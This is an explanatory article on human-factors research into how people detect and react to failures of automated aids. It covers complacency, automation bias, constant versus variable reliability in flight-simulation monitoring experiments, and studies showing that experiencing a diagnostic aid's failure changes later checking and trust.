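# How people react to automation failures: steady or varying reliability, and failures seen or only described

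## What counts as reacting to an automation failure

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. One of its older problems is what determines whether a person supervising a machine notices its errors. For example, a pilot watches the instruments while an autopilot holds the course, and an air traffic controller uses a conflict detector that warns when two aircraft may be heading for each other. In such jobs the machine is usually right, and the person is there partly for the times when it is wrong.

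How people react to an automation failure seems to depend partly on their history with the machine. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, that people were much worse at catching an aid's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Experiments on training later suggested that people check an aid's advice more carefully once they have seen it fail than when they have only been told that it can. "Failure" and "react" each cover several things, but popular summaries tend to combine these findings into the conclusion, which may be right, that people react more strongly to failures under some conditions than under others.

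### The aid and how it fails

Reliability is the share of cases in which an automated aid does its job correctly. A spelling checker that catches 14 of the 16 misspellings in a letter has a reliability of 87.5 per cent on that letter. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) likewise measured the reliability of an automatic monitor in a simulated cockpit as the percentage it detected of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block.

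A figure of this kind counts only misses, cases in which there is a problem and the aid gives no warning. An aid can also raise a false alarm, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast, or give a wrong recommendation, as when a navigation app routes a driver over a closed bridge. A smoke detector that misses small fires and one that raises false alarms might both be right nine times in ten, but their owners will probably come to treat them differently.

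Reliability is constant when it stays the same from one period of use to the next, even if it is low. A bus app that is right on seven days in ten, month after month, has constant reliability. So did the monitor used by some of Parasuraman and colleagues' participants, which consistently missed 7 out of every 16 malfunctions. Because the malfunctions came at irregular moments, operators could at most learn how often the monitor failed, not when it would fail next. Reliability is variable when it changes between periods. A bus app might be good in summer and poor in snow, and the monitor used by other participants alternated every ten minutes between detecting 87.5 and 56.25 per cent of malfunctions.

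People also learn of failures in different ways, through direct experience or through description. Direct experience means encountering a failure while using the aid and learning that it was a failure. A driver has direct experience if a navigation app sends her to a closed bridge. If it sends her along a road ten minutes slower than the best one and she never finds out, she doesn't have direct experience of the failure, and her view of the app doesn't change. Description includes reading in the manual that the maps may be out of date, or hearing about the bridge from a friend.

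### Complacency and automation bias

Aviation researchers first discussed the human side of the problem as complacency, a word that has never had a settled meaning. The coding manual of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began collecting confidential reports from pilots and controllers in 1976, described it as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", as quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, called it a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion", according to Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*. *Automation induced complacency potential*, a more recent paper on measuring people's proneness to complacency, describes it as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation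 performance".

The two older definitions describe a state of mind, and the newer one describes a kind of behaviour. An experimenter can count how often someone looks at a gauge but can't count self-satisfaction. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry on an aviation-safety reference site, includes critics' objection that the term lacks a precise definition and gives people the illusion of understanding what causes a risk. They have a point, because if the only sign that a crew was complacent is that they missed a fault, complacency doesn't explain why they missed it.

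In the testable sense of the word, people are complacent when they monitor an aid, or verify its output, less than a stated standard requires. Verifying means checking the output against independent information before accepting it. A baker who is instructed to compare the oven's thermostat with a separate thermometer every morning, but does so once a month, is complacent by the standard of those instructions. Without the instructions, or some other argument about how often a baker ought to check, once a month might be sensible.

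Automation bias is a related idea. It means using an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information, and it leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid did not signal a problem, as when a driver runs out of fuel because the warning light never came on, though the needle had pointed to empty for miles. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, as when a driver turns the wrong way into a one-way street because the navigation app directed him there, despite a no-entry sign in full view. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part, and reports that both occur in experts as well as novices.

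### Detecting, distrusting and checking

Suppose a bookkeeper uses a program that flags duplicate invoices, and one month it misses a duplicate. She may spot it and stop the payment, which is failure detection. She may lose trust in the program, meaning that she no longer expects it to perform as well. Or she may change her verification by starting to check the invoices by hand before she approves the program's list.

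Detection, trust and verification could each be taken for sensitivity to failures, but they need not go together. She can catch the duplicate and dismiss it as a fluke. She can lose trust in the program but still approve its lists because she has no time to check them at the end of the month. If a new office rule requires her to check every tenth invoice, she will verify more even though her opinion of the program hasn't changed. Detection concerns the failure in front of her, while trust and verification concern what she thinks and does afterwards.

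A pilot's report printed in full in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes a fairly pure case of lost trust. The pilot had flown for several months with a modified ground proximity warning system, an alarm that orders the crew to pull up when, for instance, the aircraft is sinking too fast or closing on terrain. The system had malfunctioned only a few times, but the pilot wrote that this was enough to create "a very real doubt in the pilot's mind" about its reliability. The pilot also called the system a great benefit. The account doesn't cover how well crews spotted the malfunctions. Prinzel, summarising earlier research, writes that trust often falls after a malfunction and then recovers as long as no others follow.

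The best-known result on variable reliability, from 1993, concerns only detection. The researchers scored whether people caught the malfunctions that the automatic monitor had missed, and did not measure trust. Summaries stating that people "react more strongly" to the failures of a variable aid therefore add claims about trust and checking that the experiment did not test. The detection score would be the same whether someone missed a drifting pointer because they trusted the monitor too much, were busy with another task, or looked straight at the dial without taking it in.

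### From incident reports to the laboratory

The question came out of aviation and its incident reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, agreed with NASA to set up the reporting system. In its first three months the system received 1,464 reports, about 62 per cent of them from pilots and other aircrew and 34 per cent from air traffic control staff. Billings and colleagues already identified increasing automation, particularly warning and alerting functions, as a source of human problems whose potential for serious trouble "may not be fully understood". Wiener and Curry (1980) also listed monitoring complex systems and designing warnings among the problem areas of the automated flight deck.

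Analysts classified some of the incoming reports under complacency, one of their behavioural categories. Wiener noticed how often the word appeared there and in accident analyses. In a 1981 seminar paper whose title asked whether the term was useful for air safety, he proposed that researchers study complacency itself to find effective countermeasures.

Prinzel attributes the crash of a Northwest Airlines jet in August 1987 partly to complacent reliance on automation. The jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats on the wings, and had not used the taxi checklist that would have shown this. The take-off warning system, which should have alerted them, did not function. In the terms used above, this looks like an omission error. However, accident files are poor evidence for such a claim because they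 include few of the failures that a crew caught in good time and thought no more about. They also cannot show how the same crew would have done with no warning system to rely on.

A laboratory can make that last comparison. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone of the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute in Oklahoma City compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none. Their earlier paper, *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task* (1982), reported what they called an exploratory study of complacency, with air traffic controllers as participants.

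Forty university students each spent two hours at a mock radar console, watching sixteen aircraft move along two flight paths. Each aircraft had a small block of text that gave its altitude and speed. The students had to spot two kinds of event. In the first, which was easy to see, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. In the second, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which a student could find only by comparing numbers across the screen. A missed event disappeared after 90 seconds.

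Half the students worked unaided. The other half got a computer message for every same-altitude pair except two, one about 15 minutes into the session and the other in its last 10 to 15 minutes. There were 24 such pairs in two hours, so the aid was about 92 per cent reliable. The experimenters told the aided students beforehand that the aid would probably miss a few conflicts and that catching them was an important part of the job.

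The aid missed two conflicts, which gave the 20 aided students 40 chances in total to catch one. They caught 35, and the unaided group caught 36 of 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to rely on the messages and do worse on these conflicts, especially towards the end. Every lapse in either group came in the last half-hour. Only speed differed reliably, and only at the aid's first miss, where the aided students took 28.2 seconds on average and the unaided students took 14.1. Some very slow responses raised the aided group's average. At the second miss the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, which was not a statistically significant difference.

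Prinzel later summarised this as a faster reaction to the second failure than to the first. The support for that reading is weak, because the aided students improved by only about two seconds. The gap closed mostly because the unaided students slowed by almost ten seconds. Experiencing the first failure may have kept the aided group from slowing in the same way, but the experiment cannot separate that from other explanations. The experiment was also small, and a difference of one lapse between two groups of 20 is consistent with either no effect on detection or a moderate one.

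Thackray and Touchstone suspected that the students stayed alert because they had been told they were the backup and took that role seriously, and both groups did rate their effort and attentiveness similarly at the end. They also warned that two hours is a short time and that future air traffic systems would fail far more rarely than the aid in their study.

According to Prinzel, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh objected instead that the session was too short for complacency to develop and that the students had only one monitoring task, whereas incident reports suggest that complacency arises when a pilot has many things to do. The objection about length looks weak, because their own experiment produced the effect within about 20 minutes. The one about competing tasks has better support, since the 2010 review gives multiple-task load as the condition under which complacency occurs.

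Researchers have since offered four explanations for why people notice some failures and miss others. The first is that when an aid performs the same way hour after hour, its user forms a fixed idea of it and stops checking. The second is that people do not take an aid's fallibility seriously until they have seen it fail. The third, from research on trust, is that people keep something like a running estimate of the aid, which changes a little with each outcome and a lot with each failure. The fourth is that people who have other work to do and an aid that seldom errs may be right to check it only occasionally.

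## The view that steady reliability makes people stop checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh thought that people stop checking a machine more because its reliability is steady than because it is high. In their view, even a poor machine, which most people would expect to keep its user on guard, can lead to neglect if its reliability stays the same hour after hour, because the user never has a reason to revise her first impression of it.

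### Premature cognitive commitment

This view draws on Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", from her book *Mindfulness* (1989). This is a mindset that forms when a person first meets a device in a particular setting and hardens when she meets it again in the same way. Prinzel quotes Langer's description of an impression that people accept at face value, perhaps because it doesn't matter at the time. It "settles unobtrusively into our minds", and most people don't reconsider it when it later becomes important.

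Suppose a new shop assistant hears on her first day that the computer's stock count is about right. She has no reason to care, because someone else does the ordering. For months the count looks about right whenever she glances at it. When she takes over the ordering, she relies on the count without checking the shelves. She came to believe the count when its accuracy didn't affect her, and nothing since has prompted her to examine that belief.

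Langer listed routine, repetition and extremes of workload among the conditions that produce this mindset, and Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that all of them can occur in an automated cockpit. When an aid performs the same way on every flight, repetition strengthens the pilot's first impression of it. A pilot whose aid does well on one flight and badly on the next should keep a more open mind and therefore catch more of its failures. The researchers predicted that the two kinds of user would start out about equally watchful and then grow less alike, since a commitment needs repetition to strengthen.

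This argument applies even if the aid is not good. A user could settle early on the belief that an aid "deals with most of these" when it deals with little more than half. This is the boldest part of the view, and its proponents seem not to have been sure of it beforehand, because they called their own result on it somewhat surprising.

### The experiment

In the experiment described in the 1992 technical report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested 24 adults, aged 19 to 43, on a simplified flight simulation with three tasks in separate windows on one screen. In the tracking task, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of its window. In the fuel task, they kept two main tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from supply tanks, while the flow rates varied and a pump occasionally stopped working for a minute. They always did these two tasks by hand. The aid helped only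 with the third task, which was to monitor four gauges showing temperature and pressure.

The pointer on each gauge normally wavered around the middle of its scale. In a malfunction, it shifted and wavered around a different point. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable intervals, four on each gauge. When the aid detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. When the aid failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. After a correct response, the pointer jumped back to the centre and stayed still for a second and a half. If the participant didn't respond, the software cleared the fault ten seconds after it began.

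For some participants the aid caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) in every block, and for others it caught 9 (56.25 per cent). For the rest it alternated between the two levels, and half of them started at the higher level and half at the lower. If the researchers divided people evenly, each of the four schedules had six people.

Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, or 12 blocks. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the aid off to simulate a catastrophic failure, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. Over the first ten blocks, the steadily good aid left each participant 20 failures to catch, the steadily poor aid left 70, and the alternating aid left 45. The two steady schedules also average 45, so people with steady aids had, on average, as many failures to find and equally reliable aids as people with alternating ones.

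During training, when participants did everything by hand, the researchers asked them to give all three tasks equal attention. Before the experiment proper, they told participants that the gauges would now be automated, so participants should focus on tracking and fuel. But they also said that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed. Everyone heard the same instructions, so these can't explain a difference between the groups. The instructions may well have affected how much everyone neglected the gauges, and critics have since argued that neglecting them was reasonable.

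### What happened

In the averages usually given for the published experiment, people detected 82 per cent of failures with the alternating aid and 33 per cent with the steady one. In the technical report, the gap was not statistically significant in the first block but was significant in all 11 later blocks, and it grew over time. After the fourth block, people with the alternating aid caught more than 80 per cent of its failures, while people with a steady aid kept catching few. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, the 1993 paper, puts the start of the gap at about 20 minutes, which is consistent with these results.

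The published accounts differ on two details. The 1992 report has 24 participants and the 1993 paper has 40, but the paper covers two experiments, so the other 16 people most likely took part in the second. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives the low level of reliability as 52 per cent instead of 56.25. This is probably a slip, because 52 per cent of 16 malfunctions is not a whole number (8.32), and both Prinzel's summary and a 1997 follow-up give 56.25.

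Parasuraman and colleagues checked three simpler explanations for why people with the alternating aid caught more faults. Both groups had similarly high detection rates when they did the task by hand, so the difference probably didn't come from initial skill. Response times didn't differ, so people with the alternating aid don't seem to have been slower and more careful. Tracking and fuel management showed no significant difference, so they don't seem to have watched the gauges at the expense of the joystick and the pumps. That last result is the most puzzling, because if they looked at the gauges more often, the time had to come from somewhere, yet it apparently didn't affect the other two scores. Perhaps both groups had a little attention to spare.

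The last 20 minutes provide perhaps the cleanest comparison. The aid was switched off and every participant faced the same 16 malfunctions per block, so the groups differed only in the kind of aid they had used before. People who had worked with a steady aid improved once it was off, but they still didn't reach the level of those who had worked with an alternating one. The steady aid's effect on their monitoring persisted after it was switched off, as one would expect if they had formed a fixed idea of it.

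The first ten minutes fit this view less well. Variation can't have affected anyone before the first switch, because until then people whose alternating aid began with a good block were in the same position as people whose aid was always good. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues describe the alternating group's advantage as "present early", and the first block did show a gap, though not a significant one. Some of the later difference may therefore reflect who happened to be in which group. Chance differences between the groups don't easily explain why the gap kept growing, but with 24 people they could have inflated it.

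### Does the level of reliability matter?

Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between people whose aid was steadily good and people whose aid was steadily poor. They used this to answer the objection that the alternating group might have done well just because its bad blocks contained many failures, since people generally detect frequent events more easily than rare ones. If so, the people with the steadily poor aid, who had seven failures in every block, should have done best, but they didn't.

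This is good evidence that a high rate of failures doesn't guarantee vigilance, but weaker evidence that the level of reliability makes no difference. The comparison probably involved six people on each side, so only a large effect would have shown up. *Automation induced complacency potential* cites another experiment in which people detected more failures when the aid was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people monitoring by hand. It is safer to conclude that consistency had a large effect in the first experiment and that the level of reliability may have had a smaller one.

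The design of the experiment may explain how participants could overlook that an aid missed seven of every 16 faults. A participant who missed a failure saw no red light and got no feedback, and the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Suppose someone with the steadily poor aid catches a third of its failures and is unaware of the rest. In each block she sees the aid deal with nine malfunctions and miss two or three, so it looks about 80 per cent reliable to her, when the true figure is 56. With the steadily good aid, the same arithmetic gives about 95 per cent instead of 87.5. Someone who checks too little therefore misses the evidence that she should check more, and a mistaken first impression can last for two hours. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask participants how reliable they thought the aid was.

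Premature cognitive commitment is also an inference from the detection scores. According to *Automation induced complacency potential*, later eye-tracking studies found that operators who missed an aid's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what the aid was doing. This is evidence that people stop checking, but it doesn't show that they stop because of a belief they formed early on.

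### The need for other work

In the second experiment of the 1993 paper, participants' only task was to monitor the gauges. They detected faults very efficiently, and equally well whether the aid's reliability was steady or variable, so the faults were evidently easy enough to see when people were looking.

Steady reliability didn't make people stop checking when they had nothing else to do, even though a steady aid gives a person with one task as much chance to form a fixed idea as it gives a person with three. A defender of the view can reply that Langer named extremes of workload as one of the conditions for premature commitment, or that a fixed idea does no harm until something else competes for attention. Both replies are plausible, but they narrow the view to steady reliability combined with a busy user. The view then doesn't predict that a person watching a single machine will neglect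 it, at least over a couple of hours.

### What the neglect costs

In a real cockpit it matters less who notices a fault than whether anyone does. Let r be the share of malfunctions that the aid catches, and d the share of the aid's misses that the person catches. The share that at least one of them catches is then

joint detection = r + (1 − r)d

The alternating aid's average r over good and bad blocks is 0.719, the same as the average for the two steady aids. With d at 0.33, joint detection is 0.719 + 0.281 × 0.33, or about 0.81, so about three of 16 malfunctions get past both the aid and the person. With d at 0.82, joint detection is about 0.95, and fewer than one of the 16 gets past both.

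The calculation assumes that people catch the same share of failures in good periods as in bad ones. If the share is somewhat higher in bad periods, when there are more failures to notice, both figures rise by about a percentage point and the gap between them hardly changes.

On these numbers, a person with the steadily good aid ends up at about 0.92, which is worse than a person whose aid is good only half the time. But a steady aid with a reliability of a little over 92 per cent would match the alternating one even if its user still caught only a third of its misses, and a more reliable one would do better. The result is therefore not a reason for engineers to make good aids worse every ten minutes.

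When the aid fails completely, r falls to zero and joint detection equals d, so detection depends entirely on the person. Parasuraman and colleagues found that the alternating schedule's advantage in combined performance was greatest after they switched the aid off. They argued that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the aid had been 99 per cent reliable until then. Their experiment couldn't test this, because even their good aid failed twice every ten minutes. Other researchers later ran studies in which an aid fails only once.

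### Attempts to make the effect go away

In the early experiments, the gauges sat at the edge of the display, away from the tasks that people did by hand, which could explain the missed failures. Singh (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved them to the centre, and monitoring was again poor with the steady aid but not with the alternating one. Twelve people without pilot training did the same three tasks over four half-hour sessions, six with an aid that was steadily 87.5 per cent reliable and six with the alternating aid. Again, there was no sign that anyone had traded one task off against another.

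Duley and colleagues went further in 1997 and superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so that a person following the circle was already looking in the right direction. This didn't solve the problem either. If people miss a shifted pointer that is roughly where they are looking, the problem seems to be attention, and telling them to keep their eyes on the instruments may not be enough.

Complacency doesn't seem to be limited to amateurs, since the 2010 review found it in experts too. Singh and colleagues extended the work to pilots in 1998. Researchers tested extra practice in 2001, and the review concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Ordinary practice might even strengthen a premature commitment, since people repeatedly encounter the aid in the same way.

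These follow-ups make it unlikely that the original result was a fluke of screen layout. However, many are very small, and they are less independent than their number suggests because they come largely from the same circle of researchers and use much the same simulation. A replication by Bagheri and Jamieson, who were outside that circle, therefore carries extra weight.

If routine makes people stop checking, one remedy is to give the task back to them from time to time, which engineers call adaptive task allocation. The handover can follow a plan based on a model of the work, or it can depend on how well the person is performing. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* that both methods improved people's monitoring of the automation.

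The remedy also seems to do little harm to performance. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 18 young adults did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of the tasks automated for the next ten and then took it back, four times over. Their performance after taking it back was not significantly worse than before the automation. Still, the remedy's success supports the theory only modestly. A spell of manual work breaks the routine, but it also refreshes a person's skill and reminds them what a malfunction looks like, and any of these could explain the benefit.

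### Why some people neglect the aid more than others

Individuals may differ widely from the averages of 82 and 33 per cent. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, to find out who is most at risk of complacency. It asks how far people agree with statements about everyday automation, for instance that cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. They expected people who view machines favourably in general to settle sooner on a favourable view of a particular machine.

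The evidence for this view is thin. In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993), 24 non-pilots did the flight tasks with a steady or a variable aid and again caught fewer failures with the steady one. Among those who scored high on the complacency scale, people with higher scores tended to catch fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.42. But if the high scorers were half the sample, a correlation of that size among 12 people could easily be due to chance. Introversion and extraversion were unrelated to monitoring. People who felt more energetic did better with the steady aid at first.

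A larger study linked worse monitoring to a different trait, complacency potential. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's 2019 review of complacency research, describes how Prinzel, DeVries and colleagues (2001) gave 40 students the scale, along with questionnaires on proneness to boredom and on everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts. The students then did the three flight tasks in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Those who scored above the median for complacency potential were worse at monitoring the automated system.

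They were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand with a joystick. Trusting an aid too much shouldn't make people worse at a manual task. Complacency scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with scores for everyday lapses. The simplest explanation is that the scale partly picked out people who are inattentive in general.

Self-confidence may matter too. Prinzel's 2002 study found that people who were confident in their ability to monitor were less prone to complacency. He called this confidence a "double-edged sword" because it also limited how they used automation to manage their workload.

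The questionnaire is also dated. Some of its items mention video recorders and card catalogues, and most are about trust in machines, with little about the habit of checking them. *Automation induced complacency potential* presents a replacement, which the researchers tested online by asking 475 people how often they would check an automated system in various imaginary situations. The answers were related to the new items about attitudes to monitoring, but not to the old scale. Asking people what they would do is a poor substitute for observing them, but the result suggests that a person's general opinion of machines is a weak guide to whether they will monitor a particular one.

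## The view that people must see an aid fail

A person's history with a particular machine may be a better predictor of how closely they watch it than their general opinion of machines. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology have studied one part of that history, namely whether the person has ever seen the machine fail. They think that experiencing a failure changes people's behaviour more than knowing that an aid can fail. Many computer users, for example, know that disks break but start making backups only after they lose something.

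If steady reliability makes people stop checking, an occasional failure by a steady aid shouldn't do much to get them checking again. On the Berlin group's view, a single failure could be enough, provided the user recognises it as a failure. The first failure should then be the most dangerous, because the user has never seen one before.

### The first failure

The gauge experiments showed little about first failures, because even the better aid failed many times. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman gave people one failure to find in a 30-minute session. Only about half of those doing several tasks noticed it, and more people noticed it when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

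People whose only task was to monitor a complex display did equally well early and late, which fits the earlier finding that people with nothing else to do neglect very little. But people who had a simple task also did worse towards the end. Competing work is a less likely explanation for their decline, and they may just have been bored.

A first-failure effect means that people do worse at an aid's first failure than at later ones. An experiment with only one failure can't show this, because it has no later failure to compare. Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment had two failures, but the students with the aid were hardly any faster at the second. Wickens and colleagues did not find the effect consistently in work from 2000.

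Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and tested over three sessions whether they could detect a single automation failure. They were poor at monitoring systems with realistic levels of reliability. When the systems were highly reliable, participants' monitoring got worse with experience, which suggests that a first failure may be harder to catch the later it happens.

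*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier experiments in which people found it hard to overrule an aid that gave wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid that identified whether ice had formed on the wings or on the tailplane. Pilots made many more correct decisions with the aid than without it when its advice was right, but fewer when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the aircraft motion they could feel contradicted it. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar loss of accuracy in military command decisions, and the loss was greatest when the aid recommended a single best option.

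The Berlin group wanted to test whether an earlier failure would protect people against such errors, so they needed a task that let them observe both what people checked and what they decided.

### Checking diagnoses on a simulated spacecraft

In the Berlin experiments, participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Five subsystems normally kept conditions such as oxygen, cabin pressure and temperature within a target range without any help. Occasionally a valve might leak or stick open, or a sensor might give false readings. An alarm then came on, and the participant had to identify the cause and send the right repair order. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click an icon as soon as it appeared, once or twice a minute.

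An automated aid raised the alarm and proposed a diagnosis. Some versions also listed steps for fixing the fault, and the most advanced one carried them out itself once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. If the repair order was wrong, the alarm stayed red and the participant had to keep the subsystem going by hand. People who accepted a wrong diagnosis therefore learned that it was wrong, unlike people who missed a failure in the gauge experiments.

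Participants could check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each was hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. The computer logged the clicks, so the researchers knew which of these each participant had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

The researchers worked out in advance which checks a person needed to make to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults required two readings and others three or four. The most complex required two readings and two interventions in the system, to tell apart two possible causes. The score was then

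verification = necessary checks made ÷ necessary checks

Someone who opened three of four necessary readings scored 75 per cent. This score measures complacency better than a count of missed faults, because people can skip necessary readings even when the aid is right. It is also strict, since every skipped reading lowers the score however reliable the aid is.

In 2008 the group scored people on all the readings relevant to a diagnosis, but in 2012 it relied mainly on a shorter list of strictly necessary ones. In the first of the 2012 experiments, participants opened fewer of the relevant readings as time went on but continued to make about 93.5 per cent of the necessary checks. Manzey and colleagues favour the interpretation that participants were learning which readings they could do without, which fits the results from the shorter list. The longer list would suggest that they were becoming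 complacent.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

The group's first work on training with failures involved 24 people, who all heard that the aid might fail. During training, the aid also gave some of them a wrong diagnosis for two of the ten practice faults, while for the others it was always right. According to the summary in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, the main result was that people who had met wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures might occur. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, about 21 per cent of participants followed it, which would be five of the 24.

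In their own experiment, published in 2008, Bahner and colleagues used missed alarms instead. They first taught 24 engineering students to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, the students practised with the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check the system. For half the students, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten practice faults. To make sure these students noticed, the researchers asked them to write down every fault and gave them feedback on their performance after each 20-minute unit.

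The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. It was right about the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. The researchers excluded one student who had not followed the instructions, which left 23.

At the tenth fault, eight of the ten students who had only heard about failures did not notice the problem before it became extremely critical, compared with two of the eleven who had experienced missed alarms in training. The groups were tiny, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The students who had experienced missed alarms also checked the system more when nothing seemed to be wrong. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they clicked on information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 in the other group.

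By the thirteenth fault, the gap had almost disappeared. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 22 per cent missed that fault, compared with 18 per cent of the others. Those who had only heard about failures had apparently learned from the tenth fault what they had not learned from the warning. This is better evidence for a first-failure effect than the single-failure experiments, because the same group did badly at one failure and much better at the next.

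However, the missed alarms made no measurable difference to how carefully students checked diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis at the fourteenth fault, about 17 of the 23 students (74 per cent) followed it, split almost equally between the two groups. These students had all already experienced at least two missed alarms, the latest at the previous fault. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had been checking more carefully from the start, opening 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it.

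The group had earlier found the reverse pattern. People who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more, but they didn't look around more while no alarm was on. Bahner and colleagues caution that this came from an exploratory analysis. Together, the two sets of results still suggest that people learned which part of the aid had failed and kept relying on the other part as before.

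Bahner and colleagues think that, in principle, distrust should stay limited to the function that failed, because people should trust each function of a machine as much as it deserves. This is inconvenient for trainers, who would have to stage a failure of every important function. Distrust may not always stay limited in this way, since Muir and Moray (1996) found that it spread from one function of a system to another.

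The result fits poorly with the broadest form of the Berlin view. If seeing a failure worked by making an abstract danger feel real, it should make people warier of the whole aid. In these experiments people seem to have learned something narrower, perhaps closer to a skill. The students who met missed alarms in training had two chances to practise finding a fault without an alarm, with feedback from the experimenter. The tenth fault of the test required the same skill, which a warning gives no chance to practise. These students' extra clicking in quiet periods suggests that their habits had changed as well as their skill, but the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of having seen the aid fail.

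### One wrong diagnosis at the start

The second experiment that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012 is the largest of the series, with 88 engineering students. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had presented it at a 2010 conference in *Misuse of automation*. Only students who passed a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults by hand could take part. As before, the researchers told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and to always cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it. During the practice trial the aid was always right.

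The students worked with the most advanced version of the aid, in four groups of 22. In two groups, the aid gave five correct diagnoses before a wrong one, and in the other two it gave 20. One group in each pair also got a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. All the students expected to work for five half-hour blocks, so none could tell when the session would end.

The table gives the number of students in each group who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

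| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One wrong diagnosis at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had experienced an earlier failure were therefore less than a quarter as likely to follow the wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant in a chi-squared test. But the comparison is based on only 11 errors. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one more student with earlier experience of a failure had followed the wrong diagnosis, the p-value would have been about 0.12.

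Nearly all of the difference also comes from the short sessions, where there were six errors against none. In the long sessions there were three against two, which is no real difference. The benefit of seeing a failure may have worn off after 20 correct diagnoses, but the numbers are too small to show whether it did.

The evidence on checking is somewhat firmer. Manzey and colleagues compared how thoroughly students in the two groups with long sessions checked the aid's diagnoses, counting only correct diagnoses. Students who had received a wrong diagnosis at the start made 97.4 per cent of the necessary checks, and those who had not made 92.0 per cent, so the second group skipped about three times as many. If a diagnosis needed three checks on average, a student would skip about five of the 60 checks in a session without an early failure, and one or two in a session with one.

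The difference in checking persisted for all four blocks, or about two hours. However, Manzey and colleagues did not compare the groups' scores from before the early failure, so some of the difference may have already existed. They argue that the students' continued checking reduced the risk of following wrong advice. Their own figures don't support this very well, because the two groups made almost the same number of errors in the long sessions, where they measured the extra checking.

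Students' trust changed differently. Before each block and at the end, they rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. The researchers placed this question among 17 others to disguise its purpose. Without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and then dropped sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end. With an early failure, it dropped at once and recovered slowly. Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for the one failure, an imbalance that researchers have since tried to explain with models of trust. Even then, trust did not reach the other group's level. A second wrong diagnosis lowered it again, but by less than the first.

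Trust partly recovered, but the amount of checking did not change. A researcher who used only a trust questionnaire might have concluded that people were losing what they had learned from the failure.

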